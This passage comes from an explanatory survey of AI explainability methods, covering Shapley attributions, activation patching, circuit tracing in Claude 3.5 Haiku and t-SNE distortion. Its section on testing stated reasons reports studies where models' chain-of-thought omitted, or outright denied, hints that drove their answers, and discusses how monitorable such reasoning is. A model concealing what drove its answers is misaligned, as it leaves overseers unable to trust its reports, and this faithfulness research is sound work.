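Here T runs over every set of the other features, n is the number of features, C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of those sets with the same size as T, and v(T) is the expected output when only the features in T are known.

The expected output depends on how the method fills in the unknown features. The conditional version (the observational one in Chen and colleagues' terms) averages over the real applicants who share Ana's known values, while the interventional version types those values into all eight applications. For Model 1 they give these expected outputs:

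| What is known about Ana | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Postcode | 0 | 0.5 |
| Income | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Debt | 0 | 0.375 |
| Postcode and income | 0 | 0.75 |
| Postcode and debt | 0 | 0.375 |
| Income and debt | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

For example, Ana and one other applicant have an income of 5. Model 1 approves only the other applicant, so the conditional figure for income is 0.5. If everyone had an income of 5, six of the eight applicants would have a margin of at least 2, so the interventional figure is 0.75.

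In the conditional column, the expected output falls to 0 as soon as either postcode or debt is known. Whichever of the two comes first gets the whole −0.5. Each comes first in half of the orderings, so postcode and debt get −0.25 each and income gets 0.

In the interventional column, adding the postcode never changes anything, so its value is 0. If income comes before debt, income contributes +0.25 and debt −0.75. If debt comes before income, debt contributes −0.125 and income −0.375. Averaging gives −0.0625 for income and −0.4375 for debt.

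Repeating the calculation for Model 2, which approves anyone in postcode B, shows why the choice matters.

| | Postcode | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, conditional | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Model 2, conditional | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Model 1, interventional | 0 | −0.0625 | −0.4375 |
| Model 2, interventional | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The conditional values are the same for both models because they depend only on the decisions about the eight real applicants, on which the models agree. Under these values, Ana's postcode counts against her even in the model that never uses postcode, and her debt counts against her even in the model that never uses debt. The interventional values come from running the model on altered forms, so they are zero for every feature the model ignores.

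Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the interventional version by treating the values entered into a program as the causes of its output, regardless of the causal relations in the outside world. In their simplest example, two features are always equal in the data, and the model returns the first and ignores the second. The conditional version still splits the credit between them.

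SHAP is a widely used software package for computing Shapley values. Its designers defined the values conditionally but computed the interventional version as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is the right quantity and that trying to "improve" it by conditioning is a mistake. Their simulations support this less strongly than their examples do, because the simulations used linear models and took a feature's true contribution to be its weight times its distance from the average. For a linear model, the interventional value equals that quantity by definition, so someone who prefers conditioning would reject the test.

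The best argument for conditioning is that it avoids unrealistic inputs. Every real applicant has a margin of 1 or 4. Setting everyone's debt to 4 creates applicants with margins of 0, 2 and 3, and one who owes more than they earn. A model may behave erratically on inputs unlike any in its training data, which then affects the scores of ordinary applicants. The problem is worse for photographs, where replacing half of the pixels with those of another picture produces an image no camera would take. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* presents both versions and notes that each has trade-offs. For someone contesting a refusal, however, blaming a feature the model never used seems the worse error. An analyst who changes the input can also reduce the problem by choosing more plausible replacement values.

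*Explainable AI needs formalization* objects that many methods, including both versions of SHAP and counterfactual explanations, give credit to *suppressor variables*, which have no statistical association with what the model predicts. Suppose a model estimates a parcel's weight from two scale readings, one of the parcel and its tray together and one of the tray alone. The tray's weight is unrelated to the parcel's, but the model has to subtract it. Crediting the tray reading therefore describes the model correctly and misleads only a reader who wants to learn about parcels.

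### What attribution scores cannot show

Even the interventional values don't show what would have reversed a decision. Under Model 1, the score for Ana's debt is seven times as large as the score for her income, although changing either by one unit would have reversed the decision. The scores compare Ana with the average applicant. Her income of 5 is average, while her debt of 4 is above the average of 2.5.

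Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result of this kind. It covers methods with two properties:

- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of baseline examples.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

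SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Integrated gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one.

Suppose a user wants to know whether raising a feature slightly would increase or decrease the output, and can apply any rule to the scores but sees nothing else. Let *specificity* be how often the rule is right when the truth is "increase", and *sensitivity* how often it is right when the truth is "decrease", each measured on the model where the rule does worst. The theorem is that specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity. Tossing a coin reaches this limit, with 0.5 for both. The same limit applies to rules for deciding whether the model responds to a feature at all.

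The proof uses the fact that attributions depend on baseline examples, which can be far from the case being explained. Suppose two lenders score people on income alone. Both give 5 points at an income of 5, and both add a point for each small step above it. If the average score across all applicants is 3 at the first lender and 8 at the second, completeness requires income's attribution to be +2 at the first and −3 at the second, even though a small pay rise would help equally at both. Bilodeau and colleagues show that changing a model only far from the case can give a feature any attribution.

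The theorem requires features that can take many values and a class of models, such as ordinary neural networks, that includes piecewise linear functions. It doesn't apply to linear models, which these methods describe correctly. It is also a worst-case result, so the scores might still usually be right for the networks people actually train. Nor does it apply to simple gradients when the changes to the input are small enough, because gradients measure only what happens near the input.

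Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the worst case is typical by training ten networks on each of five data tables and three image collections. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Simpler local methods such as LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs around one input, sometimes did much better on the tables. No method did much better than chance on images. But the image tests treated every pixel as a separate feature, so they are weak evidence about how well a heatmap picks out a larger region such as a source tag.

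Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. To find out whether a feature matters within some range, one can query the model at n random values in that range and check whether the output ever changes by more than a chosen amount. This test never reports an effect that isn't there, and its chance of detecting a real one has the form 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, where q depends on the size of the effect, the width of the range and a known limit on how steeply the output can change. If q is 0.1, 22 queries give a 90% chance of detection. Without a limit on steepness, the output could have a spike so narrow that the queries miss it. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features examined together, and their example with ten features needs about 20,000.

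*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attribution has even worse problems, because scores for single features fail on very simple functions when the features are correlated. It proposes scoring groups of features instead. It also criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for offering only negative results about standard attribution and no way forward, which seems unfair given their guarantee for repeated queries. The theorem undermines a popular way of summarising a model's responses and strengthens the case for testing the specific change someone cares about.

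### Testing the reasons a model gives

Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications, and the model explains that it refused Ana because her debt was too high. An analyst can test this explanation by changing her application and running the model again. If the model approves her with slightly less debt, the stated reason passes the test. If no reduction in debt leads to approval but a new postcode does, the stated reason is false.

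Researchers run larger tests of this kind by inserting hints. They examine the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before its answer. The usual design, which *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes, has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular option.
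3. Keep the cases where the answer switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

If a model's answer changes when a hint is added to the question, that is evidence that the hint affected the answer. Some answers would change on a second attempt anyway, so a careful test repeats the question both with and without the hint. Miles Turpin and colleagues gave an early demonstration in 2023. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts that text suggesting a particular answer shifted the models' answers significantly, though their reasoning never mentioned it. In later experiments, some models trained to reason at length denied seeing a hint that they had used. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often left out what had driven their answers, acknowledging it as little as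 25% of the time.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a keyword search on models that produce separate "thinking" text before the answer a user sees. The thinking text acknowledged the hint in 87.5% of cases and the visible answer in only 28.6%, so a user who reads only the answer would usually not learn about the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes research that separates faithfulness from *monitorability*, which is how easily the model can be monitored through its written reasoning. A model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if its reasoning omits key factors, and monitorability varies sharply between model families.

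A model can also acknowledge a hint without depending on it. If it mentions the professor's opinion and dismisses it, a keyword search would still count this as an acknowledgement. Conversely, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is plausible, because a hint might lead the model to consider a good argument for one option, and that argument might then determine the answer. The written reasoning would be accurate, but it would omit what prompted the argument, so it would be incomplete for someone who wants to know whether the professor's remark changed the answer.

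Researchers can also edit the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* describes earlier experiments in which researchers cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If inserting a mistake into a step doesn't change the answer, the answer probably did not depend on that step.

All these tests need someone to choose what to change. In a hint experiment the researchers planted the cause themselves, but in ordinary use nobody knows which of a thousand words to remove. The choice is even harder when the system being tested is an AI agent, which carries out a task through a long series of actions. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, found that SHAP and LIME ranked features consistently on an ordinary classification task. On agent tasks, the scores could show which kinds of behaviour were generally associated with success, but did not reliably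 identify what had gone wrong in a particular failed run.

Chaduvula and colleagues had more success when a language model checked the full record of each run against a list of possible faults. Losing track of the state of the task was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. This is an association, since a difficult task could cause both the lost track and the failure. To find out whether losing track caused a particular failure, an analyst would have to correct the agent's record at the point where it went wrong and rerun the task from there.

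## The case for tracing the cause inside the model

Editing Ana's application shows that her debt mattered, but not how the model used it. Suppose a programmer rewrites Model 1 so that it adds 2 to the debt and approves anyone whose income is at least that total. The two programs give the same decision on every application, so no edit to an application can distinguish them, but their internal calculations differ. For Ana, the original computes a margin of 1 between income and debt and compares it with 2, while the new version computes a required income of 6 and compares it with her income of 5.

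The difference matters little to Ana, because the same changes to her application would satisfy both programs. It matters more for language models, which people use on inputs that nobody has tested. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ask whether the model works out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalls the capital of Texas, or has memorised a similar sentence. Changing Dallas to Oakland, a city in California, would not settle the question, because the model may have memorised that answer too. Which method the model uses affects how well it is likely to handle a town that rarely appears in its training data.

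Researchers who trace causes inside a model overwrite its activations instead of its input. They need access to the model's weights, which loan applicants don't have, so the approach suits developers and auditors better.

### Causal mediation

This kind of tracing grew out of mediation analysis, a statistical method for finding how a cause produces its effect. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, illustrate it with a drug that gives patients headaches. The patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects their health, so the drug has a direct effect on their health and an indirect one through the aspirin. The researchers apply the same analysis to language models, with a neuron or another component in place of the aspirin.

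Researchers studied gender bias in GPT-2, an early language model. After the words "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" instead of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect of changing the word is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

So far this is only an input edit. To find out how much of the effect passes through a particular neuron, Vig and colleagues combine the two runs in two ways:

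- **Indirect effect.** Give the model the "nurse" sentence, but set the neuron to the value it had in the "man" sentence.
- **Direct effect.** Give the model the "man" sentence, but hold the neuron at the value it had in the "nurse" sentence.

If the neuron carried the entire effect, the first experiment would produce a ratio of 13.1 and the second a ratio of 0.14.

Vig and colleagues also tested *attention heads*, the components that move information from one word's position to another's. The small version of GPT-2 has 144 of them. On one set of sentences, changing just 10 had as much effect as changing all 144, and the first six the search selected were in two neighbouring layers. Many of the other 134 heads also affected the output, but in the opposite direction. The heads acted fairly independently, since the sum of their separate effects differed from their joint effect by at most 11.3%.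 These results are averages over many sentences, but running the same experiment on one sentence gives the effect for that sentence.

### The three runs of activation patching

Researchers now usually call this kind of experiment *activation patching*. For the Dallas sentence, it could work as follows:

1. **Clean run.** Give the model the Dallas sentence and record its activations.
2. **Corrupted run.** Give it the same sentence with Oakland instead of Dallas, so that the correct answer is Sacramento.
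3. **Patched run.** Give it the Oakland sentence again, but overwrite one activation with its value from the clean run and let the model recompute everything downstream.

A common way to measure the result is the *logit difference*. Logits are the scores a model gives to possible next words before it converts them into probabilities. Suppose the logit for Austin minus the logit for Sacramento is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The patch has then recovered half of the difference:

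recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5

A logit difference of d makes Austin eᵈ times as probable as Sacramento. Austin is therefore about 55 times as probable as Sacramento in the clean run and 2.7 times as probable in the patched run, while in the corrupted run Sacramento is about 7 times as probable as Austin. The patch makes Austin the more probable answer again, although recovery is only 0.5. With a recovery of 0.3, the difference would be −0.2 and Sacramento would still be more probable. For a single decision, whether the answer changed is worth reporting along with the recovery.

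### Which way to patch, and against what

The patch above copies a clean value into a corrupted run, which tests whether the activation is *sufficient* to restore the original answer. Copying a corrupted value into the clean run tests whether the activation is *necessary*, since the answer should change if the model depends on the clean value.

The results can differ. Suppose two components, A and B, carry information about the state. The table shows what happens when a researcher patches only A.

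| What the model needs to answer "Austin" | Clean A into the corrupted run | Corrupted A into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Clean values of both A and B | No change | Answer changes to Sacramento |
| A clean value of either A or B | Answer returns to Austin | No change |

In the first row, A is necessary but not sufficient. In the second, B is a backup for A, so A is sufficient but not necessary. A researcher who patches in only one direction would miss A in one of these cases. Joshi and colleagues cite Heimersheim and Nanda among the researchers who call for testing both directions.

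Even a sufficient activation doesn't produce the answer on its own. Completing the Oakland sentence also requires the capital of a state, so the corrupted run already contains everything the two sentences share. Patching between them can reveal only the components that carry the difference.

The choice of corrupted input therefore determines what the experiment tests, much as the choice of contrast case did for Ana. Replacing Dallas with Oakland tests which components carry the identity of the state, while replacing "capital" with "largest city" tests which ones carry the request for a capital. Replacing Dallas with Houston would be a poor choice because Houston is also in Texas. Austin would remain the right answer, the clean and corrupted scores would be almost equal, and a component that represents Texas would seem irrelevant. Some researchers corrupt the input with random noise to test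 whether anything about the word mattered, but noise can also push activations to values they never normally take.

### Estimating every patch at once

Each patch requires another run of the model. A model with 150 components has more than 11,000 pairs, so testing every connection would take thousands of runs for one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) recount in *Circuit Tracing* that the number of runs led researchers to turn to *attribution patching*, which uses gradients to estimate the patches' effects.

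The gradient is the slope of the output score with respect to an activation. For an activation a and a score L, such as the logit difference, the estimate is

effect ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted) × ∂L/∂a

with the slope taken from the corrupted run. If the activation is a list of numbers, the products are added up. One clean run, one corrupted run and one backward pass, the calculation that gives every slope during training, are enough to score all activations. To score the connection from one component to another, a researcher multiplies the change in the first component's output by the slope of L with respect to what the second component receives.

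The estimate assumes that the score changes in a straight line, which can be badly wrong. Suppose a smoother version of Model 1 approves applicants with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−4(h − 2))), where h is income minus debt. Ana's h of 1 gives her a 2% chance, and patching in an approved applicant's h of 4 would raise it to almost 100%, an effect of 0.98. But the slope at h = 1 is only about 0.07, so the estimated effect is 3 × 0.07 = 0.21. The estimate is even worse for the reverse patch, which lowers h from 4 to 1. The slope at h = 4 is close to zero, so the estimated effect is about −0.004, while the true effect is −0.98.

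Averaging the slope at several points between the two values, as integrated gradients does for inputs, reduces this error but takes more runs. Researchers can also run the highest-scoring patches to measure their actual effects. This removes false alarms but still misses any important activation that the estimate scored near zero. Attribution patching is therefore better for shortlisting causes than for ruling them out.

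### Testing a whole algorithm

Patching can locate a cause without showing what the activation represents or how the model uses it. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a formal test for this, which they set out in a 2025 article in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Their theory of *causal abstraction* compares a network with a simpler algorithm that a person can understand. The test has three steps:

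1. Write down a high-level algorithm, including its intermediate variables.
2. Align each variable with an activation, or a group of activations, in the network.
3. Run the algorithm on a base input, but give one variable the value it has for a different input, the source. Make the corresponding swap in the network, and check that both produce the same output.

The algorithm describes the model exactly if the outputs match for every swap and every pair of inputs. In practice, researchers test a sample of these and report the percentage that match.

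Take a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that it first computes S = x + y and then adds z. Let the base input be (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 1). Normally the algorithm would return 6 for the base input. With S from the source, it returns 9 + 3 = 12. Here are three networks that add correctly but store different things in their middle layer:

| Network | What its middle layer stores | Result of the swap |
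|---|---|---|
| P | x + y, and z | Copying the first value gives 9 + 3 = 12 |
| Q | x, and y + z | Copying the first value gives 9, the second 7, and both 10 |
| R | x, y and z separately | Copying the first two values gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 |

Input edits can't distinguish these networks, because all three return the right sum for every input. The swap rules out the hypothesis for Q's middle layer, where nothing corresponds to x + y.

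R passes the test, although it never adds x and y before adding z. It would also pass a test of the hypothesis that the network computes y + z first, because copying its last two values gives 1 + 5 + 1 = 7, as that algorithm predicts. A successful swap shows that an algorithm correctly describes how the network responds to these interventions, but other algorithms may do so too. A pass is also weaker evidence when the analyst has more freedom to choose the alignment.

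### Replacement models

To use causal abstraction, someone must first propose an algorithm. Ameisen and colleagues try to find the steps behind a single output without starting from a hypothesis. Most neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them poor units for this work, so the researchers first build a substitute for part of the model with units that are easier to interpret.

Most language models are transformers, in which attention layers move information between positions in the text and *MLPs* (multi-layer perceptrons) process the information at each position. A *transcoder* imitates an MLP by predicting its output from its input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) contrasts this with a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs activations. A transcoder's features therefore describe a step of computation instead of a state. In the *cross-layer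 transcoder* that Ameisen and colleagues use, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a *replacement model*, which is only a rough copy of the original. For an 18-layer research model, the best version chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers left out prompts the original got wrong and easy ones, where it was at least 80% confident. The best version's normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%.

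Ameisen and colleagues therefore make a *local* replacement model for each prompt. They add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's. They freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, at their values from the original run, and do the same for the scaling factors that normalise the activations. The local model reproduces every activation and output of the original. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same construction, notes that the match holds only on the given input, because the error terms are specific to it. The error terms would guarantee this match for any transcoder, so it is no evidence that the features are right.

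### From a replacement model to an attribution graph

An *attribution graph* shows how the local replacement model produced one output token. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The strength of the link from node s to node t is

A = aₛ × w

where aₛ is the activation of s and w is its weight on t. Suppose a Dallas feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 on a Texas feature. The link has a strength of 3. If another feature contributes 1 and an error node 0.5, the Texas feature's total input is 4.5. The contributions add up exactly because the researchers have frozen the attention patterns and scaling factors.

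Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of links. An algorithm removes the nodes and links that least influence the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes may remain. The researchers read examples of text on which each feature is active, label the features, and group similar ones by hand.

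### How Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the Dallas sentence

Lindsey and colleagues built a graph for the Dallas sentence. In simplified form, it has these steps:

1. The word "Dallas" activates features related to Texas.
2. The word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital city.
3. Both groups activate features that promote the word "Austin".

The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypasses the Texas features. It therefore shows the model both reasoning in two steps and relying on a learned association.

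All of this describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on the original model. They set groups of features to negative multiples of their normal values. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left those for naming a capital largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals instead of Austin. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for naming a capital and left the Texas ones mostly unchanged. When the researchers directly suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that was not a capital.

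Next they took the California features from the graph for the Oakland sentence. In the Dallas run, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

The swap resembles a test of causal abstraction. If the model first finds the state and then its capital, changing the state to California should change the answer to Sacramento, and it did. An unrelated disturbance might easily have spoiled the answer, but it would be unlikely to produce the substituted state's capital. The result is therefore strong evidence that the model *can* use an intermediate step, but weaker evidence of how much the original answer depended on that step. Setting features to negative values does more than remove them, and some swaps with places other than US states needed stronger changes to alter the answer.

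Ameisen and colleagues got a less clear result when they tested the separate paths for the last digit and the approximate total in 36 + 59. Suppressing features for the 6 in 36 made the model answer 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing features for the 9 in 59 should have produced 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91. The experiment is stronger evidence that the paths are separate than it is for an exact account of what each path computes.

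### When the graphs are informative

Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even in these the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that the one-quarter figure is a subjective judgement about selected prompts and does not measure how often the graphs predict the effects of interventions.

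Three kinds of omission account for many of the failures that Ameisen and colleagues describe. The first is reconstruction error. An error node feeds into other nodes, but the graph doesn't show where the error node's value comes from. When the researchers gave the model a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace why the model refused.

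Circuit tracing also misses some causes because it takes the model's attention patterns as given. The researchers asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended, and the model correctly chose option B. The graph traced the answer to a feature that marked B as correct, but not to whatever had identified 1945 as the right year, because that step depends on where the model directs its attention. In April 2026, Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability tools, announced a version of circuit tracing that includes attention.

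The graphs also show only active features, although a decision may depend on one that stayed inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default but suppressed by a familiar name. To explain why the model invented an answer about a familiar person, an analyst has to explain why those features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about known and unknown people, such as Michael Jordan and the invented "Michael Batkin", so here the supposedly hypothesis-free method also needed someone to choose which prompts to compare.

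### Whether the substitute works like the original

A more basic problem is that the replacement model may reach the right output by a different route. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that matching outputs can't rule this out, because two mechanisms that always give the same outputs in tests would count as equally faithful. The two versions of Model 1 illustrate the problem. The paper also notes the main defence, which is that researchers alter the transcoder's features but measure the effect on the original model's output.

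Ameisen and colleagues measured the agreement in two ways. First, they compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with what happened when they removed the first feature from the original model's computation. The rank correlation was 0.72 (1 would mean the graph ranked the effects in exactly the right order). Second, they made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. These results are stronger evidence for short links in a graph than for long chains.

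Some of the agreement in the published examples is also automatic, because the researchers hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that direct effects before that layer match the graph. They usually tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's actual output, such as the answer "Sacramento", as the most important evidence.

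*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes one way the substitute can go wrong. In a small artificial network whose workings the researchers knew, the transcoder matched the network's behaviour but turned a computation with several steps into a sum of single steps, so it did not show how the network reached its outputs.

The training penalty helps explain why. It keeps few features active by penalizing each one according to its activation and the length of its output weights, with the weights for all layers treated as one vector. Suppose a feature writes to two layers with weights of length 1 each. Their combined length is √2, or about 1.4, while two separate features with weights of length 1 would total 2. The penalty is therefore lower when one early feature supplies both layers than when a second feature represents the intermediate step. Ameisen and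 colleagues report a possible example from a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark. A graph from single-layer transcoders showed features for the city and the country activating each other in turn, but the cross-layer graph did not.

The method's tendency to skip intermediate steps does not undermine the Dallas result, because the method found such a step and an intervention confirmed it. But if a cross-layer graph for another prompt showed only a direct link from question to answer, that would be weak evidence that the model had memorised the answer.

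### Developments in 2026

Newer transcoders leave somewhat less unexplained. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) tests a design that distributes a fixed number of active features across the layers as needed. On 100 prompts, its replacement score was 0.617, compared with 0.577 for a design that gives every layer its own transcoder. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the words of the prompt instead of to error nodes. Completeness, which also gives credit for partial explanations, rose from 0.894 to 0.902. Even with the new design, more than a third of the influence traces back to error nodes. Neither score measures whether the features work the same way as the original model.

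The links in a graph may add information that the labels on its features don't provide. Two features can be active on similar texts and promote similar words, yet have different effects when someone changes them. A note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model help predict which features will change the model's behaviour. Anthropic asks readers to treat the updates like preliminary results from a lab meeting. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also describes this work, but reports that a literature search found no independent audit of how faithful attribution graphs are.

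The survey also describes an experiment that combined clustering with tracing. Researchers sorted the behaviour of Pythia-70M, a small language model, into thousands of clusters and built graphs for them automatically. Two clusters that seemed to share a mechanism turned out to have different ones, which shows that graphs can separate cases where the model's behaviour looks alike. The researchers did not evaluate the full set, so nobody knows how common this is.

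Other groups have extended the method beyond text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a version of Google's Gemma 3 that takes both images and text. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to FLUX.1, which generates images from descriptions. *DifFRACT* replaced all 32 targeted MLPs at once, without error terms, and the model still produced qualitatively the same images on 512 prompts. This is a stricter test than checking a local replacement model, whose outputs match the original's by construction, but it still compares only outputs.

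*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts intervention as a standard of evidence but argues that it requires too much work to use widely. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, a trained researcher can usually understand a graph's overall picture within one or two hours, although checking it can take longer. That seems practical for a few important decisions, but not for every answer a chatbot gives.

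A graph also covers only one output token. Chaduvula and colleagues observe that such methods explain a single step of inference, whereas an agent's run contains many. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) handles longer outputs by tracing selected tokens in a model's written reasoning and comparing the graphs with that reasoning. Someone explaining why an agent deleted a file would likewise have to choose which token to trace. The token that names the file may be less informative than one written much earlier, when the agent misread its instructions.

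## Whether the structure is real and whether the model uses it

Tracing a decision through a model can take hours, so researchers often start from a pattern that looks promising. That pattern may be an artifact of the method that found it, with nothing in the model to trace. Or it may be real but play no part in the decision, as when a version of Model 2 computes the difference between income and debt but then decides by postcode.

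Researchers check whether the structure is real by running the same method on data, or on a network, that they know lacks it. They check whether the model uses the structure by removing or changing it inside the model and seeing whether the output changes.

### Kleinberg's three conditions

Every clustering algorithm contains a rule about what counts as a good grouping. *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (Kleinberg, 2002) proves that no rule for grouping two or more items by the distances between them can meet three conditions that each sound reasonable.

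- **Scale-invariance.** Multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the grouping unchanged. Switching from metres to feet should not matter.
- **Richness.** For every possible grouping of the items, some set of distances leads the rule to return it.
- **Consistency.** If items in the same group move closer together and items in different groups move further apart, the grouping stays the same.

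The conditions conflict. Richness implies that some set of distances P makes the rule put all eight loan applicants in one group, and another set Q makes it put each applicant in a separate group. Suppose we divide every distance in Q by a number large enough to make them all smaller than the smallest distance in P. Scale-invariance requires the rule to still return eight groups. But moving the applicants in P's single group closer together could produce the same shrunken distances, so consistency requires the rule to return one group.

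An algorithm that repeatedly joins the closest items can satisfy any two of the conditions, depending on when it stops. Stopping at a fixed number of groups violates only richness. Stopping when the remaining gaps exceed a fixed distance violates only scale-invariance. If that limit is instead a fixed fraction of the largest distance in the data, the algorithm violates only consistency.

The theorem shows that an algorithm's designer has to choose which condition to drop, so the groups depend partly on that choice. It doesn't show that clusters are meaningless. Consistency is the easiest condition to reject. Suppose the four applicants in postcode A are spread evenly along a line and then move into two tight pairs, with no two of them further apart than before. Many people would now see two groups where they had seen one, but consistency forbids the change. The groups also depend on the units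 chosen for each column, which none of the three conditions covers. Coding postcode B as 1 instead of 10 changed the best two groups of applicants because it rescaled one column and left the others alone.

### Groups that a map exaggerates

A flat map cannot preserve all the distances in data with many dimensions. At most three points on a plane can all be the same distance from one another. If 100 items are all equally far apart, any flat map must place some pair at least nine times as far apart as another pair.

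Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, show that reducing data on individual cells from hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two inevitably distorts the data significantly. They conclude that the maps biologists make this way are counterproductive for exploration. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* reports that t-SNE and UMAP can exaggerate the differences between clusters, hide variations in density and suggest paths of development that don't exist.

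Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, explain where the exaggeration comes from. t-SNE gives each item j a neighbour probability proportional to exp(−d² / 2σ²), where d is its distance from item i. Adding the same amount C to every squared distance multiplies each of these terms by exp(−C / 2σ²), a factor that cancels when t-SNE rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The map therefore stays the same, even if C is so large that the original differences are trivial by comparison.

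The *silhouette score* measures how distinct groups are. For one item, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The item's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two, and the score of the whole dataset is the average over all items. It is close to 1 for tight, distant groups and close to 0 for groups that barely differ. Here is what happens to two groups whose members are a distance of 1 apart within a group and 3 apart between groups:

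| | Distance within a group | Distance between groups | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 1 | 3 | 0.67 |
| After adding 100 to every squared distance | 10.05 | 10.44 | 0.04 |

Both rows produce the same t-SNE maps. Bergam and colleagues prove that for any dataset with groups, and any fraction above zero, there is another dataset with that fraction of the silhouette score and exactly the same possible maps. They built one for a real dataset of 2,638 cells. The new dataset's groups were much weaker, but the two maps were hard to tell apart.

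The copy keeps the order of the distances, so each cell still has the same nearest neighbours. In this case t-SNE made a slight difference between existing groups look large. The danger is greater when the slight differences are noise. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all equally far apart and changed the squared distances by at most 1%. t-SNE produced very different maps depending on the changes. They chose the changes to have this effect, so the experiment doesn't show how often it happens by accident, but distances in high-dimensional data do tend to be nearly equal.

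The same property can also help, because random noise spread over many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE largely ignores this shared increase. So real groups can stay visible on the map when noise has made them hard to see in the raw distances.

A map can also hide structure. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed the groups clearly. When they added a single point at the average of all the others, the groups disappeared from the map. The new point was the nearest neighbour of most of the others, so t-SNE pulled them towards it. In another test they mapped 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them from fraudulent users. PCA kept most of the fraudulent users apart from the rest, but t-SNE mixed them in.

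UMAP seems to share some of these faults. In preliminary experiments, it gave similar-looking maps for the cell data and the weaker copy, and it was just as unstable when the distances were almost equal, though a single added point affected it less.

### What a map can still show

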